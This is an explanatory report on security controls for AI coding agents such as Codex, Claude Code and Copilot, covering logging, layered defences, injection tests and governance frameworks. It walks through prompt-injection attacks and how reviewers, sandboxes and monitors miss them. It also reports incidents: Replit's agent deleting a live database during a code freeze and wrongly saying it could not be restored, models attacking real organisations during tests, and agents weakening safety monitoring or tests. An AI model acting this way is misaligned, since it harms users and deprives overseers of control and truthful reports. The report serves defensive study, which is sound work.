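Ordinary security software records that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection, but it seldom records why. If an agent on a developer's laptop reads a configuration file and contacts an outside server, the records could look the same for a routine test as for a theft.

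Codex can export logs using OpenTelemetry, a common standard. The log of a task can include the user's request, each approval decision, the result of each tool call, and whether the network proxy allowed or refused a connection. The approval record also shows whether a person or a stored setting approved an action, so an investigator can tell whether to talk to the developer or fix a rule.

Codex's log export is off by default. When it is turned on, Codex records the length of each prompt, but records the text only if the settings permit it. OpenAI logs the full text of its own staff's prompts. In its public documentation, it advises other organisations to do so only if their policies explicitly allow it, because prompts can contain source code and sensitive data.

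Copilot lets an administrator choose separately whether to collect prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool output, all of which are off by default. Another option adds the developer's Copilot account, the computer's name and the local user account. An organisation can therefore trace an action to a person and a machine without storing what the person wrote, but an investigator may then not know what the person asked the agent to do. If the organisation collects everything, the logs may contain the secrets that the sandbox was meant to protect.

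Logs from a vendor's service can be incomplete. *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*, by the technology consultancy Classmethod, points out that Anthropic's Compliance API does not record every tool call, file access or command in Claude Code. It recommends combining the API with Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export and with device and network logs.

Companies may also want agents' records alongside their other security data. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported that GitHub had begun offering to stream agent activity to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. GitHub also let users sign in to Copilot's command-line version through Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

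A strict network policy can interfere with logging. If the command-line version of Codex runs with network access off, it can't send its logs to the company's server unless the administrator allows that destination. Without that exception, the most tightly restricted agents will leave no central record.

### From an alert to an analyst

OpenAI describes in general terms how it investigates alerts about Codex. In the failing test example, the process could begin when the agent follows the planted instruction and tries to send out the configuration data. Endpoint security software, which watches the laptop for suspicious behaviour, would raise an alert because a command from Codex attempted an unusual connection.

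OpenAI's triage agent, an AI system that makes a first assessment of alerts, then examines the Codex logs. The logs show that the developer asked only for a repair, and that Codex opened the file with the planted instruction just before it ran the command. They also show whether anyone approved the command and whether the network proxy refused the connection.

The triage agent passes its analysis to the security team, where a human analyst decides whether the coding assistant behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs escalation. Here, the analyst would probably escalate even if the proxy had blocked the data, because the planted instruction is still in the file and could mislead another agent. If the developer had asked the coding assistant to test a connection to that address, the same alert might need no further action.

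The triage agent reads tool results, which may include the planted instruction. That text could in principle mislead the triage agent too, and OpenAI doesn't describe any protection against this. It also doesn't publish the triage agent's error rate or say how often analysts overrule it. The process starts with an alert from the endpoint software, which may not flag it as unusual when an agent deletes the wrong file from a project folder.

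OpenAI uses the same logs to see which tools its staff have connected and how often the network policy blocks a request or requires approval. Frequent requests for one harmless site suggest that an administrator should add it to the allowed list, so that people have fewer prompts to answer.

Monitoring can fail even at a company that keeps all these records. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The same month, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps in coverage. OpenAI then widened the coverage.

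Managed settings make it harder for an agent to turn off its own logs. In Copilot, for example, managed log settings override local settings and environment variables. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a developer with administrator rights can edit managed settings stored on the machine. An agent running with the same rights and no sandbox could edit them too.

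## How the controls support and undermine one another

Defence in depth means combining protections so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that this is better than looking for one extremely dependable technique, because no single technique is safe enough. The benefit shrinks if the protections tend to fail together. For example, an agent that can edit its own settings could switch off several controls at once.

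### One planted instruction, control by control

Suppose the developer in the failing test example uses Claude Code in auto mode with the local sandbox on, and a colleague must approve each change before it is merged. A file in the repository again contains the planted instruction to send out the project's configuration data.

Managed settings take effect before the developer types anything. They can determine whether the sandbox and the automated reviewer run, but they contain nothing about the specific task or file. The later controls work as intended only if the administrator chose the right settings and those settings reached the developer's machine.

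When the agent opens the file, the prompt-injection probe scans the text but has no information about what the agent will do next. The probe doesn't withhold the file, so the model receives the planted instruction with or without a warning.

The model has more information than any other control because its input includes the developer's request, the file and the rest of the conversation. But the attacker wrote part of that input, so the model is also the control most exposed to the attack. If the model ignores the attacker's instruction, the attack ends. If it follows it, the harness receives a tool call, such as a command to upload the data.

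The harness compares the wording of the command with the stored permission rules. If an allow rule matches, the command runs without review. Otherwise, the automated reviewer compares the command with the developer's request. The reviewer doesn't receive the file, so it can't identify what prompted the upload, but it can detect that the developer didn't ask for one. In manual mode, the developer would decide from the command and a short description, probably without reading the file either.

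If the reviewer approves the command, it runs in the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. The sandbox applies the same limits whatever the command is for. The command needs permission to reach an unfamiliar address, but if the attacker sends the data to a site that the project already uses for downloads, the sandbox doesn't block it.

The colleague who reviews the code then sees a correct fix and no trace of the upload. The diff doesn't show the planted text either, because it was in the repository before the agent started. Only the logs connect the upload to the file. An investigator who reads them can have the exposed passwords changed and the planted text removed from the file.

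In Codex, the sandbox comes before the automated reviewer, Auto-review. With network access off, the upload would require a request to leave the sandbox, and that request would go to Auto-review.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose attackers plant 1,000 instructions. The model obeys 10% of them, the reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions, and the network limit fails to stop 20% of uploads. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one control makes the next no more likely to fail, 2 attacks would get past all three controls (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2).

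| Attacks remaining after | Independent failures | Dependent failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 100 (10% get through) | 100 (10% get through) |
| The automated reviewer | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| The network limit | 2 (20%) | 20 (50%) |

The last column is probably more realistic. The instructions that deceive the model are likely to be those that look most like part of the task, and a reviewer is also more likely to approve the resulting actions. An attacker who chooses a familiar destination makes both the reviewer and the network limit more likely to fail. Testing each control separately might still give miss rates of 10%, 10% and 20%, because the tests would include attacks that the earlier controls would have stopped.

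Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains the difference with a formula from research on software faults. Ghanem applies it to one model that writes code and another that checks it, but it works for any two checks. Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the chances that each check misses case $x$. If nothing but the case itself links their failures, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[m_1]\,\mathbb{E}[m_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

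where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all cases. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and two checks each miss 2% of the easy cases and 38% of the hard ones. Each check misses 20% of cases overall, and multiplying those two averages gives a 4% chance that both miss a case. Multiplying within each group gives 0.04% for easy cases and 14.44% for hard ones, so both checks miss 7.24% of all cases. This can happen even if the checks share no code or training.

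Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Each check received only the proposed action, without the user's request.

| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each | Expected if independent | Both missed |
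|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks, $n = \ln P(\text{both miss}) / \ln g$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. By this measure, the patterns and the model together equaled about 2.1 independent checks. The two models together equaled only about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of what an independent check would have.

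A check's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Yang extended the text patterns with a set for cloud services, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when a referral to a person counted as a miss. But the extra patterns stopped only cases that a group of three models already caught. An organisation choosing another check should therefore test it on the dangerous actions that its existing checks miss.

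The fixed rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't designed for. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. The near-perfect multiplication in the first row is a result for ordinary cases, so it doesn't guarantee protection against attack.

### What checks can share

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, especially among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Improving two models might therefore reduce what each one misses but increase the overlap between their remaining misses.

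Ghanem lists other things that two checks can share, including training data, the harness, the standing instructions and the sources they consult. Buying the second model from another vendor removes only part of the overlap, because both vendors may have trained on much the same public code. A conventional code scanner or a mathematical proof has less in common with the first model, but it helps only with the kinds of fault it covers. If everyone has misunderstood what the program should do, the program can pass every check based on that misunderstanding.

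It is hard to tell how much of the overlap comes from shared training. Yang estimated that case difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the overlap between models, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined. The rest could come from shared training or from kinds of difficulty the measure left out.

Shared context can make even a person's judgement less independent. As Ghanem points out, someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view may repeat the machine's mistake. A code reviewer who first reads a model's report listing no problems could miss the same flaw the model missed. Reading the change first would keep the reviewer's judgement more independent, but it would take up the time the report was meant to save.

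A single setting can disable several controls that appear separate. In Codex, full-access mode removes the sandbox. This also effectively turns off Auto-review, which reviews requests to leave the sandbox, because there are no longer any such requests.

### How controls help one another

A sandbox lets the harness run most commands without asking anyone. In OpenAI's illustrative sample, this left 720 of 10,000 actions for a person or an automated reviewer to judge. Each of those actions warrants attention because the sandbox would normally block it.

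A separate reviewer can also correct for the agent's incentives. Trębacz and colleagues note that developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

Hiding tool results from the reviewer makes it harder for one planted instruction to defeat two controls. Anthropic argues that its layers compound because the instruction has to get past the probe, influence the agent, and then produce an action that looks safe and authorised to a reviewer that does not receive the instruction. The separation is incomplete because the agent chooses the tool call. If the attacker can make the agent propose an action that resembles the user's task, the reviewer may approve it without seeing the instruction that led to it.

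The reviewer can also protect other controls. Auto mode's default rules require the reviewer to block attempts to disable logging, change the agent's own permission settings or skip a safety check before deployment. This partly addresses the risk that an agent with administrator rights will edit its managed settings, but the reviewer sometimes misses dangerous actions and could miss this one too.

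Anthropic describes reviewing a model's actions and monitoring its reasoning (the text it produces while working out what to do) as complementary, because each can catch what the other misses. A model might keep a harmful aim out of its reasoning but reveal it through its action, or state a harmful aim in its reasoning and then take an action that looks harmless.

### How controls weaken one another

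People may remove controls that interrupt them too often. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's default mode stopped for routine network requests and simple scripts, which frustrated users and often made long unattended jobs impossible. Some users switched to full-access mode, and others wrote broad allow rules. Frequent interruptions may also explain why a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in full-access mode.

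A broad allow rule does more damage in some products than in others. In Codex, it lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without asking for approval, so it removes both the sandbox boundary and human review. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command starting with `python`. One settings file let Codex start another session in full-access mode without asking.

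In Claude Code, a command that matches an allow rule skips the reviewer, but the sandbox can still confine the command if the user has turned sandboxing on. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them will inevitably be incomplete.

Auto-review checks only an agent's requests to act outside the sandbox, so it can't stop the agent from deleting a useful file or weakening a test inside the project. If an administrator makes more folders writable to reduce interruptions, the agent can change more files without review.

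Claude Code's action reviewer skips most edits inside the project on the assumption that people can review them later. But most of the merged AI-assisted pull requests that Gao and colleagues studied showed no sign of review by a second person. An edit could therefore go unchecked even in an organisation that has both an action reviewer and a code review process.

False alarms can make people ignore correct ones. When Anthropic used automated monitors to find faulty training environments for its models, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer.

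### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

A July 2026 test compared some of these controls in combination. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex ten times on each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details.

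| Model | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Full access | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The Claude results are weak evidence of how well auto mode's reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the full-access average of 0.09% covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it represents two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts.

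The effect of a second control is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rates correspond to 137 successful attacks with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. This is much lower than the 99.3% of injected actions that Auto-review caught in OpenAI's own synthetic test. The two tests used different attacks, and some tool calls may never have reached the reviewer because they didn't need approval. Attacks good enough to deceive the agent may also have tended to deceive its reviewer.

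The comparison between companies needs more caution. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so all the tested models faced attacks designed for a different model. A real attacker could tune the attacks for the target. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high". Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, where those protections might have helped.

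OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results. The zero for Claude also doesn't rule out undiscovered attacks. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack might work is still about 4%. Running each scenario ten times barely lowers that limit, because the repeats don't test new attacks.

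Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger said that the attack worked 80% of the time and that auto mode sometimes blocked the agent's own attempts to stop the harmful code. A control that blocks an agent's actions can evidently also keep it from recovering from an attack.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

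In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the production system.

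According to SaaStr, Lemkin repeated the freeze instruction eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced it. The app used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. He also had no way to discuss plans with the agent without letting it make changes. Once the model disregarded the instruction, no other control protected the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr calls the claim deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the claim may have been a guess. Lemkin was getting information about the repair from the same agent that had caused the damage, and its false claim nearly kept him from using a recovery system that worked.

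The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why it acted, because a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is accurate. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known this, he would have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app connects to the production one. When a task requires looking at live data, Replit gives the agent a read-only copy.

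This separation would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent's reason for it. It doesn't keep the live data confidential, since the agent can still read a copy. Code the agent writes also gains access to the production database once the developer publishes the app, so someone still needs to review the code first.

### Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests

Unlike Lemkin's app, which had too few controls, Anthropic's tests had several possible controls, but most of them depended on the same assumption. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner left the test machines connected to the internet, and three Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found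 a fourth incident, from January.

The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. The mistake that left the boundary open made this statement false, so the models had wrong information for judging what they found. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity classifiers to measure their full abilities, which it says is safe only if the environment contains the models. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

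The models still had evidence that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model first concluded it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious software package that real systems installed, while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated.

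In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment problem. By September, it put more of the blame on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

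The earlier conversation seems to have contributed to the bad judgement. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without that conversation, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. A second copy of a model may therefore be a useful check, but less so if it sees the first copy's conclusions along with the evidence.

Anthropic also tested which of its other controls would have caught the three main incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers it ships with its released models would have blocked all three. Auto mode and a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterward gave less consistent results.

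| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Monitor with the model's reasoning | Monitor without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to repeat the model's mistake of treating the environment as simulated. Removing the reasoning made the monitor far more effective. But the internal research model's reasoning revealed the problem, because it eventually included a statement that the model had caused harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might catch more problems than either version alone, though it would probably also raise more false alarms.

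Auto mode did poorly on the internal research model for a related reason. Auto mode's instructions allow intended security exercises, and this run looked unusually like one. Auto mode didn't receive the model's reasoning, but it could still make the same mistake because it relied on the same premise.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks suspected escapes as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks testing partners to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to write limits as instructions instead of facts. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the boundary fails and the statement "You do not have internet access" is no longer true.

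## Governance frameworks and how far they have been adopted

Anthropic decided for itself which controls to add after its cybersecurity tests. Other organisations can start from a published framework, which is a set of practices that a government, standards body or professional association recommends or requires. Several frameworks now apply to coding agents, but a company's claim to follow one may mean very little.

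### What it means to follow a framework

Suppose a framework recommends keeping logs of what agents do. If a government agency publishes this as guidance, companies can ignore it. If a company says it follows the guidance, outsiders have only that statement as evidence. The company can also pay an independent auditor to check its practices against a standard and issue a certificate, which is better evidence, but only for the parts of the business the auditor examined. If a law requires the logs, a regulator can penalise a company that doesn't keep them.

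Most of what governments have published about agents so far is guidance, but guidance can gain force over time. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect a standard for agents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. They also expect government buyers and insurers to include it in their requirements. This is a forecast, and they cite no court case about an agent.

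### The six-agency guidance

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

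The guidance covers all agents built on language models. Its examples involve work such as procurement, customer support and installing updates, so a software team has to work out what the advice means for coding. The table lists the agencies' five risk categories and adds a coding example for each.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An agent repairing a test can read production passwords |
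| Design and configuration | Permissions are too broad, out of date or checked only once | An old allow rule still lets every Python command run |
| Behaviour | An agent misreads a goal, takes a harmful shortcut or obeys an attacker | An agent weakens a failing test so that it passes |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A subagent passes on instructions from a malicious package |
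| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | A log records a deletion but not that an agent made it |

Most of the causes on Anthropic's list, including overeager behaviour and prompt injection, fit in the behaviour category. The other categories mostly describe conditions that make a bad action more damaging or harder to trace. An organisation can change many of those conditions without changing the model.

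In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The insider isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it installs the update and deletes them. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little access gets a trusted program to use its greater access for them. GitHub guards against one version of this by hiding comments from its Copilot cloud agent if the commenter doesn't have write access.

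The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is done. The system should check permission on every request, not just at start-up, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Each agent should also have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that an organisation can limit or cut off the agent without affecting a person's account.

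Cloud agents come closer to this than local ones, which run under the developer's account and can usually read most of the disk.

**Human approval.** The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. Their examples are system resets, network egress (sending data out of a network) and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, with a person added when the stakes are high.

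The agencies recommend that organisations classify actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. They also call for rollback mechanisms that return a system to a known good state. Version control already does this for code, but a production database needs its own backups.

The agencies recommend logging tool calls, decisions and changes of privilege, with tool use recorded in a form that people can read. An agent should have no write access to its logs, and a person should review any request to delete them before it is carried out. The agencies also suggest comparing agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems. They acknowledge that full logs are large and repetitive, which can make important entries hard to find.

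The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Elsewhere, however, they recommend starting with such tasks and increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and much of their advice on approval would be unnecessary if agents never did anything consequential. They probably mean that an organisation should limit agents to low-risk work until it has evidence that its controls work.

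The agencies don't define "low-risk" for programming. Writing documentation for a public project would presumably count as low-risk, and changing a payment system would not. Work in a private repository is harder to classify, because the code may be sensitive even when the task is trivial. On a strict reading, much of the daily use developers reported in JetBrains' survey would already go beyond the advice.

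The guidance also includes the option of looking for a safer way to do repetitive work, or no longer doing it, which vendors have little reason to promote. For example, a team that wants consistently formatted code can use an ordinary formatting program, which doesn't follow instructions in the files it reads.

### NIST's control overlays

The six agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. When NIST asked for advice on securing agents, it received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position, taken by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating a new one.

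NIST had already begun such an extension. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as limiting each user's access to what their job requires. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many companies choose to. Its controls are written for all kinds of systems, so NIST lets organisations adapt them with an overlay. According to the NIST project's Q&A, writing an overlay involves selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them for particular risks, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open.

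*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes the method in four steps. An organisation identifies how it uses AI, assesses the risks, chooses and adapts controls, and then compares them with the controls it already has to find gaps. In its example, the risk is that someone deliberately corrupts a model, and the matching controls include least privilege, approval of configuration changes and integrity checks. In the last step, an organisation might find that it checks the integrity of its programs but not of its model files.

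An overlay for coding agents could work the same way. Where the catalogue requires least privilege, the overlay might specify that an agent can write to only one project and cannot read production credentials. An auditor could check that much more easily than a general instruction to be careful with agents.

NIST has proposed five overlays, which cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes single agents as systems that plan and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. DHInsights, a health technology publication, gives coding assistants as an example.

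NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents, so vendors of coding agents cannot yet comply with one. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October (NIST, 2025). In January 2026, it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which is used for tasks such as credit decisions. The outline assumes that an organisation has already put in place the standard controls for a moderate-impact system (NIST, 2026). The project's page listed no other documents in the series in October 2026. Use of the overlays will be voluntary.

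In October, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST), or COSIS. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The earlier documents keep their old titles, so anyone looking for them may need to search for both names.

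### Secure software development practices

NIST has finished one related document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), also known as SP 800-218A. It extends NIST's general framework for building secure software. It covers developing AI models and integrating them into other software, not programming with AI. It also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it offers little guidance on supervising a coding agent at work.

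Its most useful point for code review is a scope note that the practices do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because developers should check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. A company that takes this approach doesn't need to know which changes involved AI, whereas Amazon's reported rule on senior approval and the Linux kernel's former disclosure tag both depended on contributors to disclose AI use.

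Several of the practices are also useful to teams that only use coding agents. Booth and colleagues recommend restricting access to code, monitoring development environments for suspicious activity and searching those environments for plain-text passwords. The search matters more when an agent can read most of a developer's disk.

The document separates recommendations, which organisations should carry out, from considerations, which they should only think about. Human review is among the considerations. Organisations should consider requiring a person's approval for security checks above a chosen level of risk, and checking that a model doesn't make significant security decisions without a person involved.

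That last point would count against automated reviewers if it were applied to coding agents, because they can decide alone whether a command runs. But NIST was addressing a different activity, and it published the document in July 2024, well before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced those reviewers. The point is better read as a reason for an organisation to consider whether to allow auto mode than as a ruling against it.

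NIST is also revising the underlying framework. It published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025 and invited comments until the end of January.

### Other frameworks that affect coding tools

**The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications**, published in December 2025, lists risks with suggested mitigations. They include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse and unexpected code execution, all of which can happen in a coding agent. The list also covers people trusting an agent too much, such as a developer who approves a harmful command because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. A team can use the list to check for types of threat it has overlooked, but OWASP doesn't certify that anyone has dealt with the risks.

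**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. The standard requires organisations to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities and keep improving their process. For coding tools, this could mean listing the agents in use, naming someone responsible for each and deciding what to log. Certification covers the management process, not the security of any one tool. An organisation could in principle be certified and still let developers use full-access mode, if it had assessed and accepted the risk.

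**The EU Cyber Resilience Act** creates legal duties for companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union. The duties are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. As adopted in 2024, the law requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when products will have to ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and manufacturers will have to supply security updates.

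The Act gives companies a reason to carefully review the code that agents write, but it doesn't tell them how to approve an agent's actions. It generally doesn't cover software a company writes only for its own use. A coding agent that customers install on their own computers can itself be a product under the Act, and its vendor then has these duties too.

**ISACA**, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, has published a blog post that proposes a way to assess coding assistants. It is not an ISACA standard. An organisation first finds out which tools its developers use, then sorts them into three tiers. Green tools handle only public code and come from vendors with strong security, and developers may use them freely. Yellow tools touch internal code and need monitoring. Red tools have access to sensitive data or come from vendors with questionable security, and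 the organisation blocks them. The organisation then adds controls to prevent, detect and correct problems, and reassesses the tools every quarter.

This is useful for a company that doesn't know which assistants its staff have installed, a problem the other frameworks mostly leave to the company. ISACA reports that organisations typically block 15–20% of the tools they find and monitor 30–40%. The rest, about half, don't fit a tier at first and need further evaluation. The post also credits the approach with cutting the time taken to fix problems by 36%, but it doesn't name any organisation or explain how this was measured.

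The tiers apply to whole products, although the same product can be safe or dangerous depending on its settings. Claude Code would get the same colour in a container with no credentials as in full-access mode on a production server, unless the assessor treated them as separate cases.

**Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct** sets out how the company's own models should behave. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. That would rule out conduct like the search for other access tokens in Anthropic's log. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Customers can therefore learn Microsoft's intentions from the code, but not how reliably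 a current model behaves. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models, which GitHub Copilot offers as well.

The table compares what the frameworks call for. It leaves out NIST's overlay for agents, which doesn't exist yet.

| Framework | Limits on access | Human approval of actions | Checks on code | Logs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Least privilege, isolation, short-lived credentials | Before high-impact actions | General checks on outputs | Detailed, and protected from the agent | Guidance |
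| SP 800-218A | Least privilege, separate environments | To be considered above a risk threshold | All code, whoever wrote it | Monitoring of development environments | Guidance |
| OWASP agentic list | Least privilege, sandboxes | For high-impact actions | Before generated code runs | Monitoring of agents' actions | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Depends on the organisation's risk assessment | Depends on the risk assessment | Depends on the risk assessment | At least while the system is in use | Certifiable standard |
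| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection against unauthorised access to the product | None | Regular security tests and reviews | Security-relevant activity in the product | Law |
| ISACA | Blocks on risky tools and on leaks of sensitive data | None | Scans before code is committed, flags in review | AI interactions | Blog post |
| Microsoft's draft code | Models must stay within the rules | Models must accept human control and shutdown | None | None reported | Company draft |

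The frameworks agree most on limiting access and keeping records. They range from firmly recommending human approval to not mentioning it, and the only law in the table doesn't require it.

### Evidence of adoption

Certificates are the easiest form of adoption to confirm. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an outside auditor, Schellman, had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages its own AI work, so a bank doesn't become certified when its developers use Claude Code. The certificate also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions auto mode lets through.

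The scope can also leave out the product a customer cares about. When Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, it named four services, including Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work, but not Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check which products it covers and when the auditor issued it.

No equivalent certificate exists for following the six-agency guidance or OWASP's list, so outsiders depend on what organisations publish about themselves. OpenAI has published part of its internal Codex configuration, and the Linux kernel project has written rules for AI contributions, but this is unusual. Gao and colleagues found few open-source projects with written rules.

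A survey suggests that many organisations lack even a list of their AI agents. According to TechInformed, an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned the survey and benefits if companies are worried. TechInformed doesn't give the sample size or explain what counted as an incident, and the figures cover agents of all kinds. They are therefore a poor estimate of how common the problem is among software teams, though they give companies a reason to check their own systems.

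ISACA's post gives a similar figure: 38% of workers admit sharing confidential information with AI tools without authorisation. It attributes this only to "research", without describing the sample or naming a sponsor.

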